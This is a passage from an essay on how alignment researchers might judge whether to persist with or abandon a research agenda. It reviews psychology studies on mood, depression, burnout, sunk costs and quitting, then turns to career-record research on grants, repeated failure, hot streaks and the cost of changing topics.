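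In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed much of this account. Brain research, mostly in rats, had convinced them that passivity is the unlearned response to long-lasting harm. Prolonged shock activates a group of serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which suppress attempts to escape. An animal can learn, however, that it has control. When it detects control, part of the prefrontal cortex quiets the brainstem cells, which also protects the animal in later trouble.

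On the old theory, a researcher who feels after two bad years that nothing they try matters has learned this from experience, even if they apply the lesson too widely. If the revised theory applies to people, long strain could produce the same passivity without any learning, and the feeling would then be weak evidence about the two years of experiments. This is a large extrapolation from rats, because a rat that stays put has not stated a belief about its prospects. The revised theory also suggests that a small project with quick results might help a passive researcher become active again. It would do so whether or not the main agenda was sound, so the recovery would not be evidence for the agenda.

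### Learning from good and bad news

A researcher's belief in an agenda depends less on one estimate than on how they revise it as results come in. Psychologists study this kind of revision by asking participants to estimate their chance of suffering a misfortune, such as a burglary, showing them the average rate for people in similar circumstances, and later asking them to estimate their own chance again. The average rate counts as good news if it is lower than the participant's first estimate and bad news if it is higher.

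People in good mental health usually revise their estimates more after good news than after bad. Korn and colleagues (2014) tested 37 people and found no such difference in those with major depression. Garrett and colleagues (2014), in *Losing the rose tinted glasses*, found the same pattern in 15 unmedicated depressed patients and 14 healthy people. Good news had the larger effect on 93% of the healthy participants, compared with 60% of the patients. The two groups responded about equally to good news, but only the healthy participants discounted bad news.

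The first independent replication came from Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* Their online study compared 56 healthy people with 54 who had moderately severe or severe symptoms of depression. Healthy participants moved their estimates 12.5 percentage points towards the true rate after good news and 8.0 after bad news. Depressed participants moved theirs by similar amounts after both, 10.5 and 11.3 points, but they had started with more pessimistic estimates. Their estimates were therefore further from the true rate when the news was good, by an average of 29 points compared with 21 when it was bad. As a share of that gap, they moved 38% after good news and 54% after bad news, while healthy participants moved 52% and 36%. By this measure the two groups were about equally lopsided, with healthy participants responding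 more to good news and depressed participants more to bad. Part of this may be arithmetic, since the same number of points is a larger share of a smaller gap.

Even updating equally on good and bad news would not show that someone had reached the right answer, because the rates describe an average person and a participant may have good reason to think their own risk is higher or lower. Critics have suspected that the good-news bias is a statistical artefact. If so, it should also appear for neutral events. Burton and colleagues reported that it did in 2022, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* describes a failure to replicate their result.

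One study avoids some of these problems by comparing people's forecasts with what later happened to them. *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Maffly-Kipp and colleagues asked 372 adults to estimate the chances of 40 common events, such as a gift or a headache, in the coming month, and repeated the survey one and two months later. People with many depressive symptoms underestimated how many good events they would experience, while people with few symptoms overestimated. When something good happened, the depressed participants readily raised their forecasts, but they tended to lower them again a month later. They were much less likely to reverse a change in their forecasts of bad events.

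Other tasks give conflicting results on whether depressed people overweight bad news or underweight good news. *How mood shapes belief updating bias in depression* (Bottemanne, Frileux and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which participants take a test and receive invented scores. Healthy people raised their expectations after good scores while depressed patients left theirs unchanged, and one study found no difference between the groups after bad scores. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Depression May Cause Us to View Success as an Exception*, depressed people may believe good feedback about a particular task and still not expect to do well elsewhere.

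That habit would be hard to spot in a researcher. Someone who says "it worked, but that doesn't mean much" may be right, since a single experiment is weak evidence about a research agenda. The habit would show only if the same person treated a failed experiment of the same size as meaning a great deal.

How people update their beliefs can also change within hours. *Evaluation of Early Ketamine Effects on Belief-Updating Biases* reports on 26 patients with treatment-resistant depression. Within four hours of a first ketamine infusion, they revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Circumstances can also change updating in people who are not ill. In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, this bias toward good news was absent in people tested both during the spring 2020 lockdown and in May 2021, but had returned by June 2022.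 A researcher who goes through a bleak year may therefore weigh the same results differently without having any disorder, though losing a bias toward good news can also be an improvement.

### Mood as information

People may also treat their mood as evidence about whatever they are judging. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested this idea in 1983. In one experiment, interviewers telephoned fewer than a hundred students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students were less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. Once they could attribute their low mood to the weather, they apparently stopped treating it as evidence about their lives. On sunny days, mentioning the weather made no difference.

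Later studies have found much smaller effects. Lucas and Lawless (2013) compared weather records with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans. Most weather conditions had no relation to satisfaction, and the rest had very small ones. This could be because weather has little influence on mood, but Yap and colleagues (2017) reported nine further tests of whether passing moods sway judgments of life satisfaction, including close repeats of the earlier methods, and the effects were mostly small or undetectable. People may still use mood as information, but effects as large as those reported in 1983 are unlikely.

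The 1983 experiment suggests a check that takes about a minute. Before concluding that the work is futile, a researcher can list other reasons for feeling low, such as a rejected paper or three nights of bad sleep. If the pessimism then fades, mood was probably responsible for much of it. If it doesn't fade, the researcher has learned little, because the influence of mood may be too small to notice or may have distorted their memories of the project over several months. The check also helps little when the work itself causes the low mood, because the researcher can correctly trace the feeling to the project and still not know whether the project is unsound or just unpleasant. If the sunny-day result holds, pointing out the cause of a good mood does less to correct its effect on judgment, so the check may not help an enthusiast much.

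### Exhaustion and thinking

Exhaustion could also impair judgment by making it harder to think through a complicated question. In *Cognitive function in clinical burnout* (2021), Gavelin and colleagues pooled 17 studies that compared 649 healthy people with 730 patients whose burnout was severe enough to need professional treatment. Overall, the patients scored 0.34 standard deviations lower on cognitive tests, which puts the average patient ahead of about 37% of healthy people. The prediction interval ran from −0.95 to +0.27, so patients in a new study might do much worse than healthy people or slightly better.

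The patients' difficulties depended on the task. They did worst on fluency (−0.53), and also did poorly on tasks that rely heavily on working memory (−0.47) and on switching between tasks (−0.41). Accumulated knowledge (−0.10) and spatial ability (−0.03) showed no significant difference. An exhausted alignment researcher may therefore know the literature as well as ever but struggle to keep several considerations in mind while comparing two agendas. This is a guess based on the component results. Only two of the studies tested abstract reasoning, the ability closest to what such a comparison requires, and only one of them found an impairment.

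Most tired researchers are still working and would not count as clinical cases. *A narrative review of the physiology and health effects of burnout* reports that studies have not identified cognitive effects in non-clinical burnout. It also cites a study of more than 16,000 American trainee doctors in which burnout was associated with lower scores on a test of medical knowledge. The difference was roughly what a trainee learns in a year. That correlation does not show which came first. Doctors who know less may find the job more exhausting, and *Cognitive functioning in non-clinical burnout* describes a possible vicious circle in which poor planning and concentration lead to burnout, which then makes both worse.

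People are also poor judges of their own impairment. According to *Objective cognitive functioning in patients with stress-related disorders*, earlier studies found little or no relation between the difficulties patients reported and their test results, perhaps because perfectionists notice every lapse. *Neural Correlates of Burnout Syndrome Based on Electroencephalography (EEG)*, a review of brain recordings, is at least compatible with this, since people with burnout showed stronger automatic responses to their own errors, though their performance may have been no worse. A researcher's feeling that they can't think any more is therefore weak evidence that their reasoning has failed. It is better to have somebody else check the argument.

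### From forty trials to a research agenda

An experimenter who controls the light knows exactly how much control each participant has, but nobody knows how much control researchers have over the success of an alignment agenda. In Moore and Fresco's meta-analysis, the depressive-realism effect, meaning depressed people's advantage in accuracy, was −0.15 in studies without an objective standard of accuracy and almost vanished, at −0.03, in studies with one. Gloom will therefore be easier to mistake for realism in a field where nobody can check the answers.

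Most of these experiments also have participants judge their own life or performance, so they bear most directly on the claim that "my contribution makes no difference". Depressed people are often too hard on themselves on that kind of question. *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms* reports that, after a decision task, depressed patients are about twice as likely as healthy people to rate their performance as worse than guessing. In *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, more depressed people expected to be chosen less often as teammates, and how often others actually chose them did not account for this.

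Whether an agenda can work is a question about the world. There are fewer results on such questions, and they give less reason to expect a large distortion in either direction. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a review posted on LessWrong, found no sign that depressed people forecast impersonal events more realistically. Climate change is a closer parallel to AI risk because it is a shared danger that unfolds over decades. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel found that people revised their beliefs slightly more after good climate news than after bad, but only in the larger of two samples.

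Few experiments involve a decision about when to stop. Some use the secretary problem, in which people see options one at a time, must decide when to take one, and cannot return to earlier ones. An earlier study found that depressed patients did better at such a task, but *Depression and Sequential Decision-Making Revisited* could not replicate this, finding no significant difference in performance. The task differs from research in an important way, because stopping means accepting something good rather than giving up the chance of it.

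These experiments are all short, but even a modest bias could accumulate over several years. Suppose a researcher starts out 30% confident that an agenda is sound, then sees ten results that should each double the odds that it is and ten that should each halve them. Their confidence should end at 30%. If they instead give good results 38% of their proper weight and bad results 54%, the shares that Hobbs and colleagues found in depressed participants, it falls to 12%. If a second researcher uses the healthy participants' shares, 52% and 36%, their confidence rises to 57%. Suppose both then respond correctly to further years without a breakthrough and give up when their confidence falls to 10%. With λ at 0.2, the first gives up after 1.2 years and the second after 12.3. A researcher who had weighed the twenty results properly would give up after 6.7 years.

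The shares in this example come from a task about misfortunes. For welcome events, Hobbs and colleagues found that both groups took in a larger share of good news than of bad. The shares were 60% and 38% for depressed participants, and 58% and 30% for healthy ones. With those figures, both researchers would end up too hopeful, at 66% and 75%. No experiment has established whether alignment researchers respond to their results as news about a success they hope for or about a catastrophe they fear.

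## Experiments on quitting too late and too early

A researcher can judge a project's chances accurately and still stop at the wrong time. In experiments, people put extra money into a failing plan if they had chosen it themselves, a tendency that can make them quit too late. People also underestimated how much they would achieve in another ten minutes of hard thinking, which can lead them to quit too early.

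### Failing plans that people chose themselves

In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, an experiment in which 240 business students played the role of a financial manager. Half chose which of a company's two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development. The others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. All the students then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the next few years, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups averaged between $8 million and $10 million.

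Giving more to a struggling division can be reasonable, since it may need the money more. But the students who had inherited the decision saw the same bad results and gave over $3 million less. Staw explained the difference as self-justification, and psychologists now call the pattern escalation of commitment. A kinder explanation is that people who made a considered choice still remember their reasons, which a few bad years may not refute. The experiment also used imaginary money. Still, when Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled the later research in 2012, responsibility for the first decision was among the factors associated with more escalation.

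On an alignment team, the person who chose the research agenda often knows the most about it and also decides whether it continues. Staw's result is a reason to give less weight to that person's wish to continue, but not to their explanation of why the last experiment failed.

### Money already spent

In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested whether sunk costs sway people even though they should not count in themselves. The first 60 people who came to buy a season ticket at a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full $15, or $2 or $7 less, for the same ticket. Those who paid full price attended an average of 4.1 of the first five plays, compared with about 3.3 for the other two groups. The groups no longer differed reliably in the second half of the season, so the effect of the price seems to have worn off within months.

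Arkes and Blumer also asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar cannot detect, when a competitor starts selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last million to finish the plane. When the plane was described as a new suggestion, with nothing yet spent, only 10 of 60 said they would spend a million on it. Some of that gap may be sensible, because participants could assume that a plane that is nine-tenths built is more likely to fly than one nobody has started.

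Milder versions of the question give smaller effects. In 2014 Many Labs, a joint replication project, asked more than 6,000 people how likely they would be to go to a football game in freezing weather. Those who imagined having paid for the ticket rated themselves more likely to go than those who imagined getting it free, by about 0.3 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the paid group would give a higher rating than one from the free group about 58 times in 100.

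A 2015 meta-analysis by Stefan Roth and colleagues separates decisions about using something already bought, such as a ticket, from decisions about investing more in an unfinished project. Research decisions are of the second kind, where the effect of sunk costs is harder to isolate because earlier investment usually also brings the project closer to completion.

### An account of motivated optimism

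Researchers invest more than money in their work. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes two years at Anthropic, first researching how to train models to use computers and later leading a team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh left in the summer of 2026, partly because of doubts that the company's existence made the world better off. Zarkesh then had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and the doubts grew. Zarkesh writes, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left."

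According to the letter, employees who believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify safety compromises that serve that end. This justification depends on a low opinion of the competitors. Employees who come to think better of those competitors have to think worse of their own work, which is painful for people whose identity rests on altruism. Zarkesh found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that work once a source of pride might have done harm.

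People can thus be confident in their own usefulness because they are pessimistic about their rivals. A researcher who checks only for excessive pessimism could miss this confidence.

This is one person's recollection, and people who have given up a job also have a motive to conclude that they were right to leave. The conversations brought both new evidence and new company, and readers can't separate the effects of the two from the letter alone. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, so competitive reasoning did not always determine its decisions. Readers can judge the argument about incentives without settling anybody's motives. It gives a reason to re-examine the evidence about competitors, but it does not show that the low opinion of them was wrong.

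### Letting a coin decide

Most people who leave a job choose to, which makes it hard to know whether leaving did them good. To address this problem, Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, used a website where undecided people tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change they were considering, and tails meant keeping things as they were for at least two months. Over about a year, the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 on whether to quit a job. Levitt surveyed participants two and six months later.

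Many people followed the coin toss. Across all decisions, heads raised the share who had made the change within two months by 25 percentage points. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, the increase was 11 points.

We can't learn much about the effect of quitting by simply comparing people who quit with people who stay. In Levitt's data, people who made a change were younger, poorer, less educated and less often married than the rest, and they probably also differed in ways nobody measured, such as how bad their jobs were. A fair coin lands heads equally often for people in terrible jobs and people in tolerable ones, so the heads and tails groups should be alike on average, and a later difference between them should come from the coin.

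The estimate of the effect is a ratio:

effect of the change = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share changing after heads − share changing after tails)

For important decisions, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale after six months, and was 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made the change. If all the extra happiness came from those extra changes, each one raised happiness by about 2.2 points (0.24/0.112). The table compares these estimates with the simple difference between people who changed and people who did not. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from Levitt's standard errors.

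| Decision, after six months | Extra share changing after heads | Simple difference in happiness | Effect estimated from the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11.2 points | 1.0 | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.4) |
| Quitting a job | 7.0 points | 1.9 | 5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) |
| Less important decisions | 29.5 points | 0.2 | −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.3) |

The estimated five-point gain from quitting a job is too imprecise to take literally. A gain that large would move a fairly miserable person to near the top of the scale, and the data are almost as compatible with a gain of less than one point. After two months, the estimated effect for important decisions was 0.6 and could have been zero.

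The method also assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the choice people make. Suppose the advice to quit made everybody in the heads group 0.1 points happier, including those who stayed, perhaps because they felt free to go. Dividing by 0.07 would turn that into a spurious gain of 1.4 points from quitting.

Despite the randomization, the participants were not typical. They were mostly young, male and educated, many came through Freakonomics, Levitt's popular books and podcast, and all were willing to consult a coin toss about a life decision. The estimates apply only to people whose decision the coin could change. This group is useful for studying when to stop, because people on the margin should do about equally well either way. If those who change do better, people like them have been waiting too long. But the result provides little evidence about a researcher who is sure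 that the work is futile, or one who has never thought of leaving.

Attrition is a separate problem. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys after two months but only 8,159 after six, partly because the study ended before 3,655 participants were due their second survey. About 30% of participants had named a friend or relative who could also report on them, so Levitt could check on people who did not respond. By those reports, people who had followed the coin were about six percentage points more likely to answer than people who had not, which may account for a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour. After six months, happy people who had made a change were especially likely to answer, which inflated the simple comparison between people who had made a change and people who had not by roughly 20%. The comparison between heads and tails was less affected, since happy people were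 not noticeably more likely to reply after heads than after tails.

The journal version, Levitt (2020), adds questions about the decision itself. Participants whose coin toss came up for a change were more likely to say they had decided correctly and would decide the same way again. People were slow to make changes, however. After two months, only half of the participants whose toss came up for a change had made it, while three-quarters of those whose toss came up for staying had stayed. After six months, about 60% of each group had followed their toss.

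Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. This bears on an alignment researcher's estimate of c, the value of the alternative. If leaving makes people happier than they expect, they have been setting c too low. But the study did not measure whether the work they left was worth doing, and a person can be happier after quitting a project that was about to succeed.

### What another ten minutes would bring

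Experiments on creative work suggest that people quit too early. In *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2015), 24 students spent ten minutes thinking of original things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner. They then predicted how many more ideas they would have in another ten minutes, and kept working. On average, they had produced 21.8 ideas, predicted 9.8 more and produced 15.0 more (d = 0.75). They correctly expected to slow down, but their output fell by 31%, not the 55% they had predicted. Outside judges rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 3, giving the later ones an average of 1.88 and the earlier ones 1.76.

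The sample was tiny, but the underestimate recurred in larger online studies with other creative tasks. Lucas and Nordgren attribute it to how difficult creative thinking feels. Most attempts to connect ideas fail, which is tiring, and people take the difficulty as a sign that they will produce little more. In another of their experiments, the difficulty made participants less willing to invest in extra time on a task, so they earned less money.

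People may also be unable to tell how close they are to a solution. Lucas and Nordgren cite a 1987 study by Metcalfe and Wiebe, in which people solving math problems could tell when they were nearing the answer, but people solving insight puzzles had little idea until just before they found it. If research on a new alignment method resembles the puzzles, researchers will feel far from success almost as often a week before it as a year before it, so the feeling has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The feeling is better evidence on routine work, where difficulty is often an accurate guide to how the task will go.

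*The creative cliff illusion* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2020) reports eight later studies that compared how creative people expected to be during a session with how creative they were. Participants expected their creativity to decline, but it stayed level or rose. They may have assumed their ideas were getting worse because the ideas came more slowly or took more effort, as *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking* suggests. The illusion also appeared in a sample with a lot of relevant knowledge.

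All this happened within minutes, and Kellogg Insight (2016), a magazine of Nordgren's business school, notes that it is unclear whether the 2015 results hold over hours, days or weeks. Nordgren advises people to keep going when their ideas so far are inadequate, because better ones probably exist. That is safe to assume about Thanksgiving dishes, but an alignment agenda may have no solution to find. Persisting with an agenda can also take much longer. Allen's *Keep Brainstorming* suggests that each member of a team put in another hour and meet again the next week, whereas an agenda might take another two years.

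When a project may be unsound, people who expect too little from further work can still stop too late. The students forecast about 65% of what they went on to produce. Suppose a researcher underestimates λ, the yearly rate of breakthroughs on a sound project, by the same proportion, with the other figures as before (a 30% belief that the project is sound, V = 50 and c = 1). If the true λ is 0.2, the researcher stops after 6.6 years, close to the correct 6.7. If the true λ is 1, the researcher stops after 4.0 years, a year too late. A low estimate of λ makes each further year look less worthwhile, but it also makes years without results less discouraging, and in the faster field the second effect is larger.

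One person can easily make both mistakes. A researcher may drop a line of thought after a frustrating hour, when they had little to lose by trying for another hour, and stay for years with the agenda they founded.

### Letting go of a goal

Other researchers have studied how people fare when they give up a goal they cannot reach. In 2003 Carsten Wrosch and colleagues distinguished between disengagement, which is withdrawing effort and commitment from an unattainable goal, and reengagement, which is finding and pursuing another goal. *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities* describes these tendencies as independent dimensions of personality. According to *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals*, evidence from Wrosch and colleagues linked disengagement to better psychological well-being and physical health.

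*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) pooled 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. People who gave up goals more readily had somewhat less distress (r = −0.12), including less stress (−0.25), anxiety (−0.21) and depression (−0.14), but they did not score higher on positive well-being, such as satisfaction with life. People who took up new goals more readily had both less distress (−0.21) and more well-being (0.26). Dropping a hopeless goal may therefore bring relief, while a sense of purpose may depend more on having another goal to pursue.

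These correlations are modest, since an r of −0.12 accounts for little more than 1% of the differences in distress. Only about a third of the studies followed people over time or ran an experiment, and Riddell and colleagues rate the overall evidence as low to moderate in quality. The results of *Individual differences in goal adjustment* also conflict with these correlations, because people who disengaged more readily had less positive emotion, self-esteem and belief in their own abilities.

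Most of this research also concerns goals that are already out of reach. It can show that letting go of such a goal need not be harmful, but it can't help a researcher judge whether an agenda is hopeless.

Riddell and colleagues also report findings that bear more directly on alignment teams. Earlier work suggests that people find it harder to give up goals they hold for their own reasons than goals others press on them, and many people in AI safety chose the field out of conviction. Theories of goal adjustment also predict harm when people give up on a goal inwardly but keep working on it, like a researcher who no longer believes in an agenda but still runs its experiments. In several experiments, people who dropped an unattainable smaller goal often made more progress towards the larger aim it served. Similarly, dropping one agenda can be part of continuing to work in AI safety.

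The meta-analysis also examined what precedes disengagement. Disengagement was associated with feedback that a particular goal was unsuitable (0.45, from only three studies) and with an "action crisis", in which setbacks pile up and people weigh whether to continue (0.36). It had no clear association with unpleasant moods and emotions (−0.10), and even the top of that estimate's confidence interval, 0.09, would be a weak link. Optimism was associated with reengagement (0.41). If the same holds for alignment researchers, a loss of hope may do more to keep them from taking up a new agenda than to make them leave a failing one.

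## Career records of scientists who failed, persisted or changed direction

Experiments on quitting cover minutes or months, while records of grants, papers and citations cover the decades of a research career for many thousands of scientists. These records share a weakness, survivorship bias, which is the error of judging everyone by the people who stayed. If only the strongest of the discouraged researchers remain in the data, discouragement will seem to have helped them.

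Some people are missing from these records from the start. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) points out that funders score every application but usually see results only from those they fund. In 2018, Barnett and colleagues examined whether applications that divided reviewers later drew more citations, but they could use only the 227 of 2,063 applications that were funded.

### Just below the funding line

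*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares junior scientists who narrowly won an R01 with those who narrowly missed one. An R01 is a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) research grant, worth an average of $1.3 million over five years in this study. Funding depends largely on reviewers' scores, so applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff should be much alike. The sample had 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses who applied between 1990 and 2005, and the groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including earlier publications and citations.

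Near misses were more likely than narrow winners to leave the NIH system. A year later, the share still active was 11.2 percentage points lower among near misses, and in year seven the gap was 11.8 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss raised a junior scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the system within ten years by 12.6 points, or about one additional departure for every eight near misses. Demoralization may have been part of the reason, but so may the loss of $1.3 million, and the data can't separate the two. "Active" meant applying for or receiving NIH grants, so some who disappeared may have continued their research elsewhere.

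Among the scientists who stayed, the near misses did better than the narrow winners. Both groups published about the same number of papers per person. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits, meaning they were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. The near misses' papers also averaged more citations, 32.3 against 27.0, though citations vary so much from paper to paper that this gap is only 0.08 standard deviations.

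Wang and colleagues tested whether selection explained the gap. They removed the narrow winners with the fewest hits and the most papers until the same share of both groups remained. This necessarily raised the narrow winners' hit rate, but the near misses' odds of a hit were still 17% higher. They concluded that selection may have contributed to the gap but could not fully explain it, and that the setback itself seemed to have improved the people who persevered. They looked for causes of this improvement, such as new topics, better collaborators or a change of institution, but found nothing that explained it.

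The removal test can miss some selection, as an invented example shows. Two groups of 100 people, one funded and one rejected, all publish equally often. In each group, 30 strong people have a hit rate of 20% and 70 ordinary people have a hit rate of 10%. In the funded group, 30 people leave at random, and the 70 who remain (21 strong, 49 ordinary) average 13%. In the rejected group, 40 ordinary people leave, and the 60 who remain (30 strong, 30 ordinary) average 15%. Removing ten ordinary people from the funded group makes the groups the same size but raises its average only to 13.5%. The remaining 1.5-point gap looks like an effect of rejection, even though rejection improved nobody.

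Researchers later repeated the comparison with data from 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. Near the funding line, rejected applicants who reapplied had again drawn more citations in the meantime. But the rejected group had no clear advantage when the comparison included people who never reapplied, so the earlier result probably depended at least partly on who chose to reapply.

A rejected alignment researcher therefore has little reason to expect the setback to make them stronger. They also have little reason to treat a near miss as evidence that their work is poor, since applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff were similar. A score far below the cutoff may be better evidence. Winning a first grant doesn't ensure further funding either. In *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, Haggerty and Fenton (2018) followed 1,496 scientists after their first major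 grant from one NIH institute, and 43% of them failed to win another.

### Failing more than once

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, studied longer runs of failure in 776,721 R01 grant applications by 139,091 scientists, the start-up ventures of 253,579 people, and 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations. They counted a grant application as a success if NIH funded it, a start-up if it went public or sold for a high price, and an attack if it killed someone.

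In the records, attempts improved on average before a success, but long runs of failure were more common than luck alone would produce. If success were pure luck, later attempts would be no better than earlier ones. The long runs also suggest that not everybody learned from failure, because such learning would have made them rarer than under luck alone.

To explain this, Yin and colleagues built a model in which an attempt has many independent parts, such as a grant proposal's budget and its preliminary data. Each part has a score between 0 and 1. For the next attempt, a person finds the best version of each part from the last k attempts. If that version scores x*, the person replaces it with probability

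p = (1 − x*)^α

and otherwise reuses it. The score of a replacement is random. A higher α means that people are more willing to leave a good part alone.

With α = 0.6, a person replaces a part that scores 0.9 about 25% of the time, usually with something worse. Someone who looks back at only one attempt (k = 1) then loses the good version. Someone who looks back at two (k = 2) can still recover it on the next attempt, and loses it only after two bad replacements in a row, about 5% of the time. When k is below the threshold of 1/α, here 1.67, attempts stop improving after the first few, while above it they keep getting better and quicker to prepare. Two people who learn in almost the same way can therefore have very different records.

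The model predicts that the time between failures will shrink for people who eventually succeed and stay about the same for those who don't. Yin and colleagues found this pattern in all three datasets. The two groups' first attempts were about equally good, but only the people who eventually succeeded did better on their second. Both groups had failed about as many times before their last attempt, so the number of failures alone was not enough to distinguish them.

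The evidence on quality is weaker than the size of the datasets suggests, because it comes from people with long runs of failure, including a few hundred grant applicants. The preprint *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* reports a p-value of 0.093 for the eventual winners' improvement between their first and second applications. The published version reports 0.046 and uses a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement and so halves the p-value.

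### Improvement as a sign for one person

Yin and colleagues also used only the timing of applicants' first three failures to try to predict who would eventually win a grant, and reached an AUC of nearly 0.7. Given one applicant who later succeeded and one who did not, the method would rank the successful one higher about 70% of the time.

That is useful for a funder with thousands of applicants, but it is weak evidence about one person. If the prediction scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best single cut-off classifies about 65% of each group correctly, so a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. An initial estimate of 30% would rise to 44% after a favourable result or fall to 19% after an unfavourable one, and changes of this size should rarely settle whether to quit.

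The definition of failure further weakens a slowing pace as a sign that the work is futile. Yin and colleagues counted people as unsuccessful if they had not succeeded and at least five years had passed since their last failure, so this group consists of people who stopped. Somebody who is losing heart may take longer over each new attempt and then leave, in which case slow attempts would predict quitting whatever the merits of the work. A researcher who treats their slowing pace as proof that the work is futile may be slowing down because they are demoralized.

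The model also rests on the assumption that better parts make a better attempt. That is reasonable for grant proposals, since NIH funds some every year and scores those its panels review. But a team with an unsound alignment method can write cleaner code and run experiments faster each time without getting closer to a method that works. Improvement between attempts is evidence about the agenda only if what improves is connected to the agenda's goal.

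A lack of improvement may be more informative, because the model provides a possible reason for it. According to the preprint, people who stagnate in the model work no less than the others but change more, including parts that were already good. A researcher whose last three projects each started from scratch could ask what they might have kept. The data only partly support the model's explanation, because Yin and colleagues could check the reuse of ideas only among successful applicants, whose later abstracts introduced fewer new terms.

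### Exploring before a hot streak

Starting afresh can also be useful. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied bursts of high-impact work in the careers of 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. They measured impact by auction prices, film ratings and citations over ten years.

For each stretch of a career, they calculated how widely a person's work was spread over different topics or styles:

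H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of works on topic i and n is the number of works. Ten papers on one topic give H = 0, ten papers on ten topics give H = 1, and five papers on each of two topics give 0.3. H was unusually high before a hot streak and unusually low during it.

Scientists who explored and then focused were 19.2% more likely to begin a hot streak at that point than they would have been if streaks began at random points in their careers. For example, a baseline chance of 10% would rise to about 12%. The chance was below the baseline for scientists who focused without exploring first or explored without focusing afterward. The topic they settled on was usually not the latest, most cited or most popular of those they had tried.

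These are associations, and the discovery may cause the focus rather than the reverse, because someone who comes across a promising result has good reason to drop other topics and pursue it. Liu and colleagues controlled for career stage and the impact of earlier work, but they could not observe when a scientist first saw that an idea was good.

Survivorship bias is a problem here as well, because researchers can't measure the shift around a hot streak in a career that ended during the search. Suppose 100 people explore for five years, 70 find nothing and leave, and 30 find a topic and do well with it. A study of long careers would contain mostly the 30, so exploration would look like reliable preparation for success.

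For somebody who doubts a research agenda, the result at least makes a few years of scattered work look less like failure. They can't use it to decide when to stop exploring, because the start of a hot streak can be recognized only after later work has succeeded.

### The cost of moving to a new topic

Researchers who give up on an agenda often have to work on something they know less well. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how such changes affect the impact of researchers' papers. For millions of papers, they compared the journals each paper cited with those its authors had cited in earlier work, and called a large difference a pivot. Papers closest to their authors' earlier work were highly cited 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the most distant papers. The penalty appeared across nearly all fields and has grown over the past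 five decades.

People may pivot because their old work was going badly, which would make pivots look worse than they are. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at outside shocks, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew many scientists into new topics regardless of how their old work was going. They still found the penalty. The measured penalty is probably too small, since large pivots were also less likely to be published and an unpublished paper can't be a hit.

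An anonymous reviewer of the working paper, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), objects that it doesn't explore the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggests that the rewards may come at a different time, and questions measuring distance by journals instead of fields. The timing matters to anyone planning a move, because a person who switches has to put in the work of learning at the start and may need years to make up for it.

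The penalty for changing discipline begins before people have a reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants who want to change discipline are at a disadvantage in PhD admissions. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. If admissions committees held them to a higher standard, those admitted should have been stronger than average, so selection is unlikely to explain their poorer results. The admissions disadvantage was about three-quarters smaller for applicants recommended by someone who published in the new discipline, though that evidence is only suggestive.

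In the stopping rule p = c/(λV), a difficult change of direction lowers c, the value of the alternative. Suppose it halves c from 1 to 0.5, with λ = 0.2, V = 50 and a starting belief of 30% as before. The cut-off then falls from 10% to 5%, and the researcher should continue for about 10.5 years instead of 6.7. Switching alignment agendas will often be a much smaller change than moving from biology to economics, so it may lower c only slightly.

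### When the field itself changes

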